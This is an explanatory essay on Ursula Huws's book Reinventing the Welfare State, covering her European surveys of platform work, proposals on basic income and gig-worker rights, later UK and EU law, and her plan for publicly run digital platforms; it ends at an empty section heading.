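# Ursula Huws's "Reinventing the Welfare State" and the case for public digital platforms

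## The surveys and the diagnosis behind the book, 2016 to 2020

Pluto Press published *Reinventing the Welfare State*, by the labour researcher Ursula Huws, in September 2020. The book covers the British welfare state, the system of public services, benefits and social insurance that took shape after the Second World War, and proposes that public bodies deliver some of those services through digital platforms. A digital platform is an online service that matches customers with suppliers, as Uber does for taxi rides and Deliveroo for meals, and usually takes a share of each payment. Platform work is paid work that people find or manage through such a service, such as driving, delivery, cleaning, or computer tasks done at home.

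Huws has long studied how new technology affects jobs. She was Professor of Labour and Globalisation at the University of Hertfordshire when she did the research behind the book. She has also edited the journal *Work Organisation, Labour and Globalisation* and directed Analytica Social and Economic Research in London.

### A book for an election it missed

In her preface, which appears in Portuguese in the Brazilian edition, *Reinventando o Estado de bem-estar* (2022), Huws says she hurriedly wrote a first draft in the summer of 2019, just after finishing a large study of platform work in Europe. A general election looked likely, and she wanted the findings to reach the public before the parties wrote their manifestos. She also feared that socialists would respond to years of spending cuts by promising to return to the 1970s, or to 1945.

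The election came in December 2019, sooner than Huws expected, and the book missed it because publishers' deadlines were tight and an operation that autumn stopped her writing for several weeks. She finished the draft in February 2020. After the pandemic arrived, she added material on office staff working at home under electronic surveillance, badly paid couriers risking infection to supply them, and neighbours organising food deliveries online. She writes that ideas that had looked utopian in the first draft now seemed within reach.

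The book has nine chapters. After the introduction, the early chapters cover what happened to the welfare state, the labour market and gender equality. Later chapters set out proposals on redistribution, a universal basic income, workers' rights and public platforms, and the last chapter discusses the way forward.

### Counting platform work

The study consisted of 14 online surveys in 13 countries between January 2016 and May 2019. The countries were the UK (twice), Sweden, the Netherlands, Germany, Austria, Italy, Switzerland, Estonia, Finland, Spain, France, Slovenia and Czechia. The main sponsors were the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a social-democratic think tank, and UNI Europa, a federation of service-sector unions. National bodies such as Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) also contributed money. The polling company Ipsos MORI collected the answers and the university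 analysed them. Huws gives the total as 28,000 people in a 2020 article for The Conversation, but the sample sizes in the full report add up to 29,436, or about 2,100 per survey.

The researchers never asked respondents whether they did "platform work", because few people would know how to answer. Spencer, Syrdal and colleagues (2022) describe the steps they used instead in *Assessing bias in online surveys using alternative survey modes*. Respondents first said how often they looked for work on certain kinds of website, with a few named as examples. Those who had looked said how often they found paid jobs there, and those who had found some said which kinds of work they did and how often. The researchers then decided from these answers who counted as a platform worker.

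The best-known result is that the share of UK adults aged 16 to 75 who did platform work at least once a week doubled, from 4.7% in 2016 to 9.6% in 2019. *The Platformisation of Work in Europe* (2019), by Huws, Spencer and colleagues, also reports that in 2016, 5.7% did it at least monthly and 9.3% had ever done it.

Huws's earlier articles use the loosest measure of platform work. Huws (2016), in *Making the gig economy work*, wrote of 9% of the population "experimenting" with work for platforms, and Huws (2017), in *A new bill of workers' rights for the 21st century*, put 9% of "the UK workforce" in the gig economy. Comparing that 9% with the 9.6% for 2019 misleadingly suggests that almost nothing had changed.

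The word "workforce" is also a mistake. The 2017 pamphlet equates 2.7% of this group with 1.3 million people, which implies a base of about 48 million. That is roughly every adult up to 75, and far more than the 32 million or so in work. Her 2020 article has a similar problem. It equates 9.6% with 5.5 million people, but 9.6% of the roughly 49 million people in the survey's age range is 4.7 million.

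Later counts have produced very different results. Spencer and Huws analysed a 2021 repeat of some of the questions for the TUC's *Seven ways platform workers are fighting back*. Cockett and Willmott (2023) used the official Labour Force Survey, which covered 79,561 people in early 2022, for *The gig economy*, a report for the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers. Yuliya Vanzhulova Tavares, a doctoral candidate writing in the Work Foundation's *The face of insecurity*, used Understanding Society, a large survey that follows the same households over time. There is also a 2017 online survey for the government, which the OECD has reviewed.

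| Count | Population | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huws and colleagues, 2016 | UK adults, 16–75 | weekly | 4.7% |
| Huws and colleagues, 2019 | UK adults, 16–75 | weekly | 9.6% |
| Government survey, 2017 | population of Great Britain | past 12 months | 4.4% |
| TUC, 2021 | working people, England and Wales | weekly | 14.7% |
| Cockett and Willmott, early 2022 | people in work, UK | past 3 months | 1.4% |
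| Work Foundation, 2023 | economically active, UK | not specified | 13.2% |

The 14.7% figure cannot be compared directly with the earlier 4.7% and 9.6% because it excludes pensioners, students and others outside the labour market. Spencer and Huws recalculated the earlier surveys on the same basis and got 5.8% for 2016 and 11.8% for 2019. By this measure, platform work grew by about a quarter between 2019 and 2021. Comparing 14.7% with 9.6% would overstate the growth as about half.

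The Labour Force Survey is much harder to reconcile with these findings. It found that about 464,000 people had done such work at some point in three months. The TUC's figure amounts to 4.4 million people doing it every week, roughly ten times as many, even though a survey covering a longer period should find more people.

Surveys that use online panels may overstate how many people do platform work, because people who answer questionnaires online for a polling company may well be the sort who pick up other odd jobs there. The government's researchers adjusted their 2017 results for this kind of selection bias. Cockett and Willmott consider the Labour Force Survey estimate the most accurate to date because its sample is large and robust.

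The Hertfordshire team had anticipated the objection. In spring 2017 they commissioned a face-to-face survey in Britain, which found 4.9% doing platform work weekly, almost the same as the 4.7% online. This supports the online result, but less than it seems to, because the face-to-face interviews took place 14 months later. If platform work was on its way to doubling by 2019, steady growth would have taken it to about 6% by spring 2017, so the online figure may have been somewhat high. Nobody checked the 2019 figure offline. In Switzerland, the online survey found 10.0%, while a telephone check found 4.4%.

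Spencer and colleagues attribute the Swiss gap to the telephone survey, in which interviewers have to read out long lists of options and people are reluctant to admit to low-status or undeclared work. They may be right, but an online panel with too many keen internet users would produce a gap in the same direction. They offer suggestive evidence from two countries for their explanation over this one. A skewed panel should exaggerate frequent platform work most, but in both countries the gap was widest for people who had ever done platform work.

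The online panels can hardly account for a tenfold difference by themselves, since face-to-face interviews in Britain came so close to the online figure. The questions probably matter more. Asking people about named websites may remind them of small jobs they would otherwise forget, or it may lead to counting some who found ordinary work through a website. There is no official definition to settle which. According to the CIPD's *UK gig economy*, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) gave the lack of a definition as its reason for having no official count of gig workers when it answered an information request in 2021. The estimate of growth between 2016 and 2019 is more reliable than the estimate of the level, because the same company asked the same questions both times.

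Huws also concluded from the surveys that platform work mostly tops up other income. In every country, the largest group of platform workers got less than a tenth of their income from it, and most of those who often did it had full-time jobs. One British interviewee cleaned for an agency at the minimum wage and did extra cleaning through a platform. Another drove deliveries for an employer and used an app to find loads for the journey home. In Vanzhulova Tavares's analysis, by contrast, platform work was the main job for 62% of those doing it. The disagreement matters because Huws's diagnosis starts with second jobs.

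### Short of time, short of money

A worker whose main job does not cover the bills may find extra work through a platform in the evenings. The longer day leaves her too tired to cook and with no time to clean, so she orders a meal or books a cleaner, often through another platform. This uses up part of her extra earnings, so she needs more work. Her orders also create more of the same low-paid jobs for other people. Huws calls this a vicious cycle in which "time poverty chases money poverty". Public spending cuts make it worse by taking away services such as meals on wheels and respite care, which leaves households with more to do or buy.

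Her main evidence is the overlap between workers and customers. In the UK in 2019, 5.2% of adults provided taxi services through apps and 4.8% both provided and used them, so 92% of the providers were also customers. In her article she calls this category "taxi", but the survey combined taxi and delivery services. For household services such as cleaning and repairs, the figures were 5.5% and 4.9%, or 89%. About 31% of all adults used the taxi and delivery apps. If providers had used them at the same rate, around 1.6% of adults would have done both, a third of the 4.8% in the survey.

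This is what the cycle predicts. But the comparison defines workers as people who provide the service every week, and customers as anyone who uses it even once a year. Taking one taxi a year doesn't show that someone is short of time.

More tellingly, the TUC essay reports that 37.4% of weekly platform workers used taxi or delivery apps at least weekly in 2019, against 2.7% of people who never did platform work. By 2021 the figures were 58.5% and 12.3%, although a change in the question makes the two years harder to compare.

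But other explanations also fit the findings. A person who drives for an app already has it on her phone, knows how it works, and probably lives in a city with many drivers. Younger people are more likely both to work through platforms and to buy from them. The published comparisons do not measure free time, and each survey used a new sample, so they cannot show whether anybody began ordering meals after taking a second job. To test the cycle, researchers would have to follow the same households and record their hours and spending before and after they started platform work.

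The pattern by income is also awkward. Huws had expected the better-off to be buying services from the poor, and was surprised to find customers at every income level: 44% of the richest quarter, 30% of people on middling incomes and 22% of the poorest quarter. Her surprise is fair, since 22% of the poorest quarter is a lot of people, but the richest quarter were still twice as likely to be customers. If "middling" means the half of the population in between, the richest quarter supplied about 35% of the customers and the poorest about 17%. The cycle may well describe some low-paid households, but plenty of the demand comes from people who can simply afford the services.

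### Does the welfare state take from the poor?

Huws's second criticism is of the welfare state itself. In her 2017 pamphlet for the campaign group Compass, one of the texts on which the book draws, she argued that the system once moved money from capital to labour but now works as "a redistribution from the poor to the rich".

Huws begins with who pays tax. Corporation tax and taxes on personal income and capital had fallen as a share of national income, while revenue from indirect taxes had grown, mainly because VAT, the sales tax, rose to 20%. Sales taxes take the largest share of income from people who spend everything they earn. Huws cites the tax campaigner Richard Murphy, who calculated that VAT took 12.1% of the income of the poorest fifth of households and 5.9% for the richest fifth.

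Huws then examines who receives public spending. Much of housing benefit, which helps poorer tenants with their rent, goes to private landlords. Money from health and education budgets goes to drug companies, developers with long contracts for public buildings, and outsourcing firms such as Serco and G4S. She regards tax credits, which topped up low wages and cost about £30 billion a year by 2015, as a subsidy to employers who pay too little to live on.

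The tax figures alone are not enough to support the conclusion, which depends on the balance of taxes against benefits and services. Even with VAT, the richest fifth pays more in pounds, because 5.9% of its income is more than 12.1% of an income less than half as large. The state as a whole can also redistribute towards the poor even if its tax system is unfair to them. For example, if a household with an income of £10,000 pays 40% in tax and one with £100,000 pays 35%, they pay £4,000 and £35,000. If the state spends the £39,000 equally on both, the poorer household gains £15,500 overall and the richer one loses the same amount.

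In its regular analysis of taxes and benefits, the ONS compares the direct and indirect taxes each fifth of the population pays with the cash benefits it receives and the cost of the services it uses, such as schools and health care. Huws's claim is wrong if taken literally, because the ONS has long found that the poorest fifth receives more than it pays and the richest fifth pays more than it receives, even though indirect taxes take a larger share of poor households' income.

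Huws could reply that such accounts credit housing benefit to the tenant and tax credits to the worker, while her question is who ends up with the money. That's a reasonable question, but the answer depends on what would happen without the payment. Employers gain from tax credits only to the extent that wages would otherwise have been higher, and landlords gain from housing benefit only to the extent that rents would otherwise have been lower. Huws treats the whole tax credit bill as a subsidy to employers and estimates neither effect. With outsourcing, most of what a contractor receives pays for staff and supplies, and the patient still gets the treatment. The company's gain is its profit, plus whatever the service costs beyond what a public provider would have charged. Some public money meant for the poor very probably ends up with landlords, contractors and low-paying employers, but the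 pamphlet does not show how much, and the share would have to be enormous to reverse the overall direction of redistribution.

### Against going back to 1945

Clement Attlee's Labour government built the British welfare state after 1945 on the plans of William Beveridge, who had named five "giant evils": squalor, ignorance, want, idleness and disease. It provided universal health care, secondary education for all and national insurance. Huws admires much of this, and thinks most British people still use it as their standard of decency.

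Her first objection is that the conditions behind the postwar welfare state have gone. In 1945 most large employers were national companies that feared communism enough to make concessions. Workers with and without secure jobs had queued for rations together, and they lived on the same council estates and used the same clinics. Unions backed benefits for everyone partly out of self-interest, since a jobless worker with an income was less likely to undercut their members or cross a picket line. Today an employer can move the work abroad or bring in migrant labour through a contractor, and the people competing for a job may never meet. Huws thinks this has broken the old solidarity, and that a government cannot restore it by re-enacting the postwar laws.

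She also objects to nostalgia for post-war Britain, which she described in 2017 as "pretty hellish" for people who were black or gay, and for women who became pregnant outside marriage. Women with intellectual ambitions faced ridicule. Only a privileged minority ever had the permanent full-time job, with sick pay and a pension, that people now remember as the norm.

That job also depended on someone else, usually an unpaid wife, doing the cooking, cleaning and care at home. The labour movement never agreed what to do about this. Some wanted the state to take over housework and childcare, some wanted wages for housework, and others relied on social pressure to make men do their share. Meanwhile, most households came to need two earners. In *Turning the clock forward* (The Progressive Post, 2021), Huws lists the growth of two-earner households, with less time for housework, among the pressures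 on European welfare states, alongside ageing populations and cuts in public services. A return to the standard job of 1945 would not solve the problem of who does the housework, so the demand for delivered meals and hired cleaners would remain.

The benefit system has the same origins. It still sorts people into the employed and the unemployed, and the employed into employees and the self-employed, even though a growing number of them, as Huws put it in 2017, do not know from one hour to the next when they will be working.

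## Proposals for income and workers' rights, and the law since 2017

Huws set out her ideas on income and employment law in 2017, in the Compass pamphlet and the openDemocracy article *The key criticisms of basic income, and how to overcome them*. The wording in the 2020 book may differ.

### Benefits for people with irregular work

A courier who has logged in to an app and is waiting for orders fits neither of the benefit system's categories, "in work" and "unemployed". Huws argues that such workers lose out under both. If they claim as unemployed, officials can cut off their benefit for refusing even badly paid work. If they take casual work, they often cannot claim when it runs out. Without a minimum income to count on, they cannot plan ahead.

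This describes the older unemployment benefits better than Universal Credit, the single benefit that was replacing them in 2017. Universal Credit goes to people in and out of work, and it rises when an employee's wages fall. But for self-employed people, after their first year, it is generally calculated as if they earned at least a "minimum income floor", even in months when they earn less. The floor is roughly the minimum wage for the hours officials expect them to work. Suppose a rider's floor is £1,600 and she makes £900. Universal Credit falls by 55p for each extra pound of earnings, so she gets £385 less than an employee who also earned £900. Huws's complaint is strongest here, because the rider gets less purely because she is classed as self-employed.

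### Basic income, with safeguards

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a means test or a work requirement. It would remove the problem, since nobody would have to show which category they were in. Huws supports the idea, but in the openDemocracy article she describes four ways it could do harm if a government introduced it without other measures.

Employers might pay less because they know the state will top up wages, as Huws believes they did with tax credits. She accepts that a guaranteed income could also push pay up, since people who have one can turn down bad jobs and strike for longer. To guard against lower pay, she proposes a high minimum wage that also protects people paid by the task.

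Collective bargaining could suffer too. In parts of continental Europe, unions negotiate industry-wide agreements under which employers pay towards pensions, health insurance or childcare. If the state gave everyone an income, employers might stop paying and leave the cost to taxpayers. Huws would therefore protect existing company pensions, strengthen unions' ability to bargain, and make employers keep contributing.

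Her third worry is that a government could treat the payment as a voucher and let public services decline. The same sum is worth much less to a disabled person who has to buy expensive care. Huws wants guarantees that services will stay collective, universal and good.

Finally, if only citizens qualified, refugees and other migrants could become an underclass that employers exploit. Huws suggests basing entitlement on residence instead of nationality.

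Some of these safeguards are much firmer than others. Parliament could put a residence rule and a higher minimum wage into the same law as the basic income, but protecting public services depends on every later budget, because no government can bind its successors to spend money.

Many trade unionists reject basic income altogether. Coote and Yazici (2019) wrote *Universal Basic Income* for Public Services International, a federation of unions representing 20 million public service workers. They argue that the payment would entrench low pay and insecure work, and they find no evidence that it would give workers more bargaining power. They would rather spend the money on public services and better social protection. Their main objection is that a payment big enough to live on is unaffordable, and an affordable one is too small. They cite cost estimates of 20 to 30% of national income for most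 regions of the world, and simulations in which a full or nearly full scheme raises British welfare spending by more than two-thirds.

The report's foreword also calls basic income regressive, because billionaires would get the same payment as everyone else. But this leaves out the tax that pays for it. If the average income is £50,000, a 10% tax could give everyone £5,000. Someone on £20,000 would gain £3,000 and someone on £100,000 would lose £5,000. The objection about cost is harder to answer, but the one about wages is less settled than the report suggests. Coote and Yazici point out that most trials have been short and limited to people on low incomes, so they provide little evidence of whether a permanent, universal payment would raise or lower workers' bargaining power.

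Huws agrees with the unions that it matters who pays for a basic income. Because sales taxes fall hardest on poor households, a basic income funded from general taxation could largely redistribute money among the poor. She argues that employers must help pay through higher National Insurance contributions, a tax on their wage bills. She doesn't insist on a basic income if the labour movement cannot agree on one. A government could start by raising universal payments such as child benefit, although she thinks this would leave the division between "in work" and "unemployed" in place.

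Neither of the 2017 articles gives an amount for the payment or a total cost, and it is unclear whether the book does. Paying £100 a week to the UK's roughly 55 million adults would cost about £286 billion a year, before any savings on other benefits. That is more than all National Insurance contributions, from both employers and workers, now raise. Employers could pay part of this but hardly all of it, and economists generally find that workers bear much of a tax on wages through lower pay.

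Companies pay these contributions for employees but not for self-employed contractors, so a higher rate to fund the basic income would also make it more profitable to label people self-employed. Platforms that do so would contribute nothing for them. Huws's reform of employment law should therefore come before her basic income, or at least at the same time.

### Who counts as self-employed?

British law divides people who work for pay into three groups. Employees have the full set of rights, including protection from unfair dismissal. "Workers" have a smaller set, including the minimum wage and paid holidays. The self-employed have very few. No single test separates the groups, so tribunals weigh factors such as who sets the pay, who supplies the materials and whether the person can send a substitute. Huws objects that badly paid people and their unions have to pay for these cases, and that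 those who bring them risk their livelihoods.

Her bill of rights would replace this with a procedure:

1. Parliament defines self-employment narrowly. Genuine freelancers work autonomously for several clients, negotiate their own pay, decide how to do the work and can hire assistants.
2. Everyone else who works for pay is a dependent worker.
3. The burden of proof falls on whoever employs them. A company that says a person is self-employed has to prove it.
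4. Platforms count as temporary work agencies unless they can prove that they are something else.
5. All dependent workers have the same rights. Besides the minimum wage, holiday pay and union membership, these include rights to challenge customer ratings, to a fair procedure before suspension or dismissal, to data protection, and to a hotline or other direct contact with the company.
6. Labour and safety inspectors get enough money to investigate when workers or unions ask them to.

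A Deliveroo cyclist can log in when she likes, deliver for a competitor and send a friend in her place, which makes her look like a freelancer. But she cannot negotiate her fee, and Huws's definition of self-employment seems to require every condition to be met. Under Huws's proposals, she would therefore be a dependent worker. Deliveroo would have to prove otherwise, and in the meantime she would get the minimum wage and holiday pay. She could contest a low rating from a customer who blamed her for a slow restaurant. Deliveroo could not close her account without following the agreed procedure, and she could call an inspector if it broke the rules on pay or safety.

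The pay condition decides her case, but other people would meet it too. A journalist who writes for five magazines at their standard rates cannot negotiate either. The law would have to classify the journalist as a dependent worker of all five, or let tribunals weigh the conditions against each other, which would bring back the uncertainty Huws wants to remove.

The agency rule has a different weakness. Huws writes that people working through platforms classed as agencies would automatically become employees under existing regulations, but this is wrong in Britain. Agency workers there usually have the status of "worker", between employee and self-employed, and must wait 12 weeks for the right to the same basic pay as the client's own staff. The regulations also cover only people who have agreed to do the work personally, so a rider with the right to send a friend instead might not be covered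 unless Parliament gave Huws's new definition priority.

### The same rider in British law

Matthew Taylor's review of working practices for the government recommended reversing the burden of proof in tribunal cases in July 2017, five months before Huws's pamphlet made a similar proposal. The courts and governments that have since adopted positions closer to hers had many other sources for the idea.

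In February 2021, the UK Supreme Court decided in *Uber v Aslam* that Uber's drivers were workers. The judges looked at how the work was done rather than relying on Uber's contracts, which treated drivers as independent businesses. Uber set the fares and the terms, penalised drivers who turned down too many trips, managed them through customer ratings and restricted their contact with passengers. The court also held that drivers were working whenever they were logged in, within their area and ready to accept a trip. The ruling is close to how Huws would treat drivers, although it gave them the middle status of worker and not full employment. It came more than four years after they first won at a tribunal. Uber then promised at least the minimum wage, but only from when a driver accepts a trip, which leaves waiting time unpaid.

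In November 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain, which wanted Deliveroo to negotiate with it over riders in north London. The court held that the riders had no employment relationship for the purposes of the human right to form and join trade unions, mainly because they could send a substitute almost without restriction. Minimum wage law, which was not at issue in the case, also covers only people who undertake to do the work personally, so the same substitution clause is an obstacle to riders claiming the minimum wage.

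Reversing the burden of proof might not help a Deliveroo rider much. Since 1998, minimum wage law has presumed that a person who claims the wage is entitled to it unless the other side proves otherwise. Deliveroo could prove otherwise by pointing to the rider's right to send a substitute. Huws's definition of self-employment matters far more to the rider than who bears the burden of proof.

Today, a Deliveroo rider who counts as self-employed has no legal right to the minimum wage, holiday pay or sick pay from the company. In 2022 Deliveroo signed a voluntary agreement with the GMB union that guaranteed riders at least the minimum wage plus costs while they were on an order, but not while they were waiting for one. In *Delivery Services* (Dodds and Timms, 2026), a parliamentary question and answer, the government said that it "recognises that many gig economy delivery riders are self-employed".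 Companies should give riders safety information, but riders must make sure that their own vehicles are safe.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 changes little for the rider. It became law on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Employment Rights Act 2025 economic analysis*, and strengthens sick pay and union rights. Bryn Jones, writing in GLRC Perspectives (2025) while the bill was still in Parliament, also highlighted a new Fair Work Agency to enforce employment law. The agency is the part of the Act closest to Huws's call for stronger inspectorates, but its inspectors cannot enforce a minimum wage that the rider isn't entitled to. Other measures had not started by June 2026, when Linklaters' *Government launches consultation on zero hours and similar contracts* described planned rights to guaranteed hours, reasonable notice of shifts and payment for cancelled ones.

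The Act did not change the three categories. At the 2024 election, Labour had promised to consult within a year on a single status of worker, which would have come closer to Huws's dependent worker. In a Commons debate on 15 April 2026, a Labour MP complained that there was still no sign of it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The consultation finally opened on 14 October 2026, with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026), but it is narrower than what was promised. Osborne Clarke's *Employment status*, a law firm's summary, describes targeted changes that would keep workers and employees separate, with a single status as a longer-term goal. The summary suggests that even a genuine right to send a substitute might no longer be enough to settle someone's status, which could matter a great deal to the Deliveroo rider. Law360's *UK Seeks To Make Worker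 Status Harder To Deny* also predicts that companies will find it harder to argue that their staff are self-employed. According to Jones (2026), in *Reynolds vows to close bogus self-employment loophole*, the minister Jonathan Reynolds has said that closing the loopholes would bring the living wage to up to 100,000 people. That number is about a fifth of the lowest recent count of platform workers.

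The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, and the government has not said when any changes would take effect. The consultation does not cover the separate tests of status for tax and social security. The rider could therefore become entitled to the minimum wage and still be self-employed for tax, so Deliveroo would pay no National Insurance contributions for her. Her new status would not necessarily free her from the minimum income floor in Universal Credit either.

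### The European directive and the ILO convention

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closer to Huws's position on the burden of proof. When the facts show that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* says that public authorities can also start the process, so workers don't always have to go to court first.

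The presumption is still weaker than Huws's. She would treat everyone as dependent unless proven otherwise, while the directive first requires evidence of control, judged by national law and practice. A court that took the British judges' view of substitutes might find too little control to apply the presumption. The directive also covers only platforms, and it lets governments exclude tax and social security cases from the presumption.

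The directive is more definite about suspensions than Huws's "agreed procedures". Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, and that platforms must tell people how automated systems judge their performance. Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

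Only four of the 27 member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had introduced parts of the directive. None of these laws covers riders in Britain, which has left the EU.

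Employee status doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) examine food delivery in Germany, where subcontractors hire riders for the platforms. Germany's upper house of parliament wants platforms to employ riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher think a ban on subcontracted labour would help. The rights Huws proposes would apply whoever the employer was, but a rider may struggle to collect unpaid wages from a small firm that can disappear. Her agency rule targets the platform and does not specify what happens when another company hires the riders.

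The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions agree labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work in the platform*. OnLabor, a labour law blog, praises the convention because its core protections do not depend on employment status, which is true of several of them. Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), self-employed riders can also ask for a written explanation of important automated decisions and a review if a platform suspends them. Platforms must involve people in this process "as appropriate", which is vaguer than the EU rule.

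Pay and social security still depend on employment status, however. The convention guarantees the minimum wage only to people in an employment relationship, and governments need only consider extending it to others. Platform workers must get social security on terms as good as those of other people with the same status, so a self-employed rider in Britain would get no sick pay, like other self-employed people there. Governments must make sure that platforms classify people correctly, based mainly on the facts of the work, but the convention contains no presumption of employment and no rule on who bears the burden of proof. It binds only countries that ratify it, and since it takes effect a year after the second ratification, it cannot come into force before June 2027.

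### Social protection after reclassification

Antonucci and Palier (2026), in *Can the welfare state protect workers in the age of platform work?*, distinguish three ways to give platform workers social protection. Governments can make them employees, bring them into the schemes for the self-employed, or create special schemes for them. Huws's bill of rights takes the first approach for nearly everyone. She allows for special schemes to provide genuine freelancers with pensions, sick pay and parental leave, unless a basic income makes these schemes unnecessary. Basic income fits none of the three approaches, because people receive it whether or not they have a job.

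Antonucci and Palier also argue that access to benefits depends on both the benefit rules and how informal platform work is in a given country. This limits what a change of legal status can do. A rider who rents somebody else's account and gets her share in cash has no earnings record in her own name, so she may never benefit from an employment right or an insurance scheme. She could receive a basic income based on residence if she was legally resident and the authorities knew she was there.

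## The proposal for public digital platforms, 2020 to 2021

A basic income and stronger employment rights would make life easier for people who work through platforms, but private companies would still own the platforms and take a share of each payment. Huws therefore also proposes public digital platforms, which a public body or a local partnership answerable to residents would own or control and use to deliver services. She calls the result a "digital welfare state", though many other writers use that phrase to mean the digital systems that governments use to administer and police benefits.

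### What to keep and what to change

Huws wants to keep the way platforms such as Uber match supply and demand in real time. Uber's software can find a free driver near a customer within seconds. In The Progressive Post in 2021, she argued that this kind of matching could make public services more efficient and responsive.

In her 2020 article for The Conversation, Huws put the platforms' usual cut at 20–25% of each transaction and complained that very little of it reaches the local economy. Most of the profits go abroad through tax avoidance schemes, while other people pay for the infrastructure, training and health care that the companies rely on. Workers get insecure jobs under digital surveillance. A public platform would answer to residents, offer decent jobs and keep more of the money in the area.

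### Care, transport, meals and food

Social care is Huws's main example. English councils buy much of their home care from private agencies, often as visits of a fixed length. A care worker with 15 minutes to wash and dress someone has to rush, and she comes at the scheduled time, whether or not the person needs her then. Huws would use an algorithm to send care workers in response to people's needs, including unpredictable medical ones.

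That could fix the timing of visits, but probably not their length. Visits are short mainly because councils lack money. Better scheduling might save some travelling time, but most of the time needed for longer visits would have to come from a bigger budget. Matching by availability also tends to send a different person each time, which matters much more to someone with dementia who needs help in the bath than to a taxi passenger. The software would have to favour familiar workers, and some residents would then wait longer.

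Private companies are expanding into care before councils have solved these problems. Oxfam's *Care & the Platform Economy in the UK* (2025) reports that digital platforms increasingly provide childcare and adult care in people's homes.

Huws also suggests transport to hospital appointments and to school. Her idea works well for hospital trips, because patients rarely know when an appointment will end and could request a ride once it has. It is a poor fit for the school run, since every child has to arrive at about the same time each morning and a scheduled bus is enough.

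Public platforms could also deliver fresh meals, free to housebound people who qualify and for a fee to everyone else. Paying customers would help cover the cost of the kitchens and drivers. Some of these customers would be workers caught in the cycle of time and money shortages that Huws describes.

In 2021 Huws added emergency childcare. A parent whose childminder falls ill at seven in the morning may need a replacement by eight. The replacement must already have passed background checks and be free that morning, so the platform has to pay people to be on call or find people willing to work at an hour's notice.

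Huws's last proposed use, food supply, goes beyond the welfare state's traditional role. Bristol already had a sustainable food strategy, and she thinks a platform could help carry out such plans. Local producers could use it to supply hospitals and schools, shops could send perishable leftovers to food banks, and gardeners could share what they can't eat from their allotments. Real-time matching arguably suits this use better than any other on her list. Bakers can't know in the morning how much bread will be left at closing time, the bread won't keep, and collecting it, unlike nursing, requires no professional qualification.

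### From a phone call to a wage

The following illustration, with invented prices, shows roughly how Huws's proposals fit together. She does not describe how a request would pass through the system.

An 81-year-old woman rings the council's platform at two in the afternoon because the daughter who usually helps her is ill. The council has already assessed her as entitled to an hour of free personal care a day. She also wants an hour of cleaning, which she has to pay for. The software looks for care workers who are on shift nearby and have the right training, and puts one who has visited her before at the top of the list. The worker accepts, arrives at five and stays for two hours.

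The platform charges £30 an hour, so the two-hour visit costs £60. A voucher from the council covers the hour of care, and the woman pays £30 for the cleaning. A neighbour who did not qualify for free care would pay £60 for the same visit. The worker's wage is the same in both homes. She earns £14 an hour for the visit and half an hour of travel, which comes to £35. The other £25 has to cover her holiday pay and pension, the employer's taxes, training and the cost of running the platform.

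Vouchers are attractive because people who pay and people who don't would share the same workers and the same queue. Services only for the poor often deteriorate, partly because nobody with influence uses them. But vouchers also bring back some of the problems Huws wants to escape. She would give free or discounted services according to "social need", so somebody has to decide who is needy enough, and people who narrowly fail to qualify will resent it.

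It also matters whether the voucher is for an hour of care or for £30. A £30 voucher buys less care each time the price goes up, which is the risk Huws saw in a badly designed basic income, whereas with a voucher for an hour the council bears that risk. Huws does not specify in her articles which she means, but the hourly voucher fits her principles much better.

Her broader aim is decommodification, which means taking a good or service out of the market so that people receive it by right instead of buying it. She told the Brazilian researcher Rafael Grohmann (2021), in *Os laboratórios do trabalho digital*, that the postwar welfare states had done this for some services, but that privatisation and outsourcing later reversed much of it. She also said that digital capitalism was now extending the market to sociability and affection. By that standard, her public platform is a compromise, because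 the woman receives the first hour of the visit by right but still has to buy the second.

### Who would run the platforms

Huws is deliberately flexible about ownership. In her article for The Conversation, she suggested municipal control or public-private partnerships. In the introduction to *Reinventing the Welfare State* (2020), she also mentions existing institutions, co-operatives and social enterprises (businesses with a social purpose), and says she is not proposing "dogmatic solutions".

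Who runs the platform affects what a resident can do if her care worker keeps arriving late. If the council runs it, she can complain to her councillor and vote against him. In a platform cooperative, which its workers, its users or both own and govern, she may have a vote on how it is run. In a public-private partnership, she depends on the council to enforce a contract that she has probably never seen. Huws has criticised outsourcing firms for profiting from public budgets, yet she accepts partnerships without saying what would stop the private partner from doing the same.

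Huws wants public-sector unions to help develop the services, make sure that the new jobs do not undercut existing ones, and help set up training, professional development and management for the new staff. Her interview with Grohmann suggests that home care workers could be hard to organise. She points out that couriers can organise fairly easily because they wait at the same busy spots and recognise each other by their bags, whereas cleaners work alone in other people's homes. Home care workers also work alone in other people's homes, and most of them in England have private employers, where public-sector unions are weaker. A union seat on the board might not give them much influence unless the platform also helped them to contact each other.

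In her preface, Huws writes that many solutions will probably come from alliances in a town or region rather than from central government. She partly blames the electoral system, which pushes each party to write a complete, costed manifesto and to disparage its rivals' ideas. She thought the neighbourhood food schemes of the pandemic resembled her own proposals.

A council might not need its own platform to provide a public service. Huws told Grohmann about an Indian city that let a private delivery platform keep operating during lockdown only if it also carried food from street vendors. This approach works only while the company wants something from the city.

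### The Tredegar precedent

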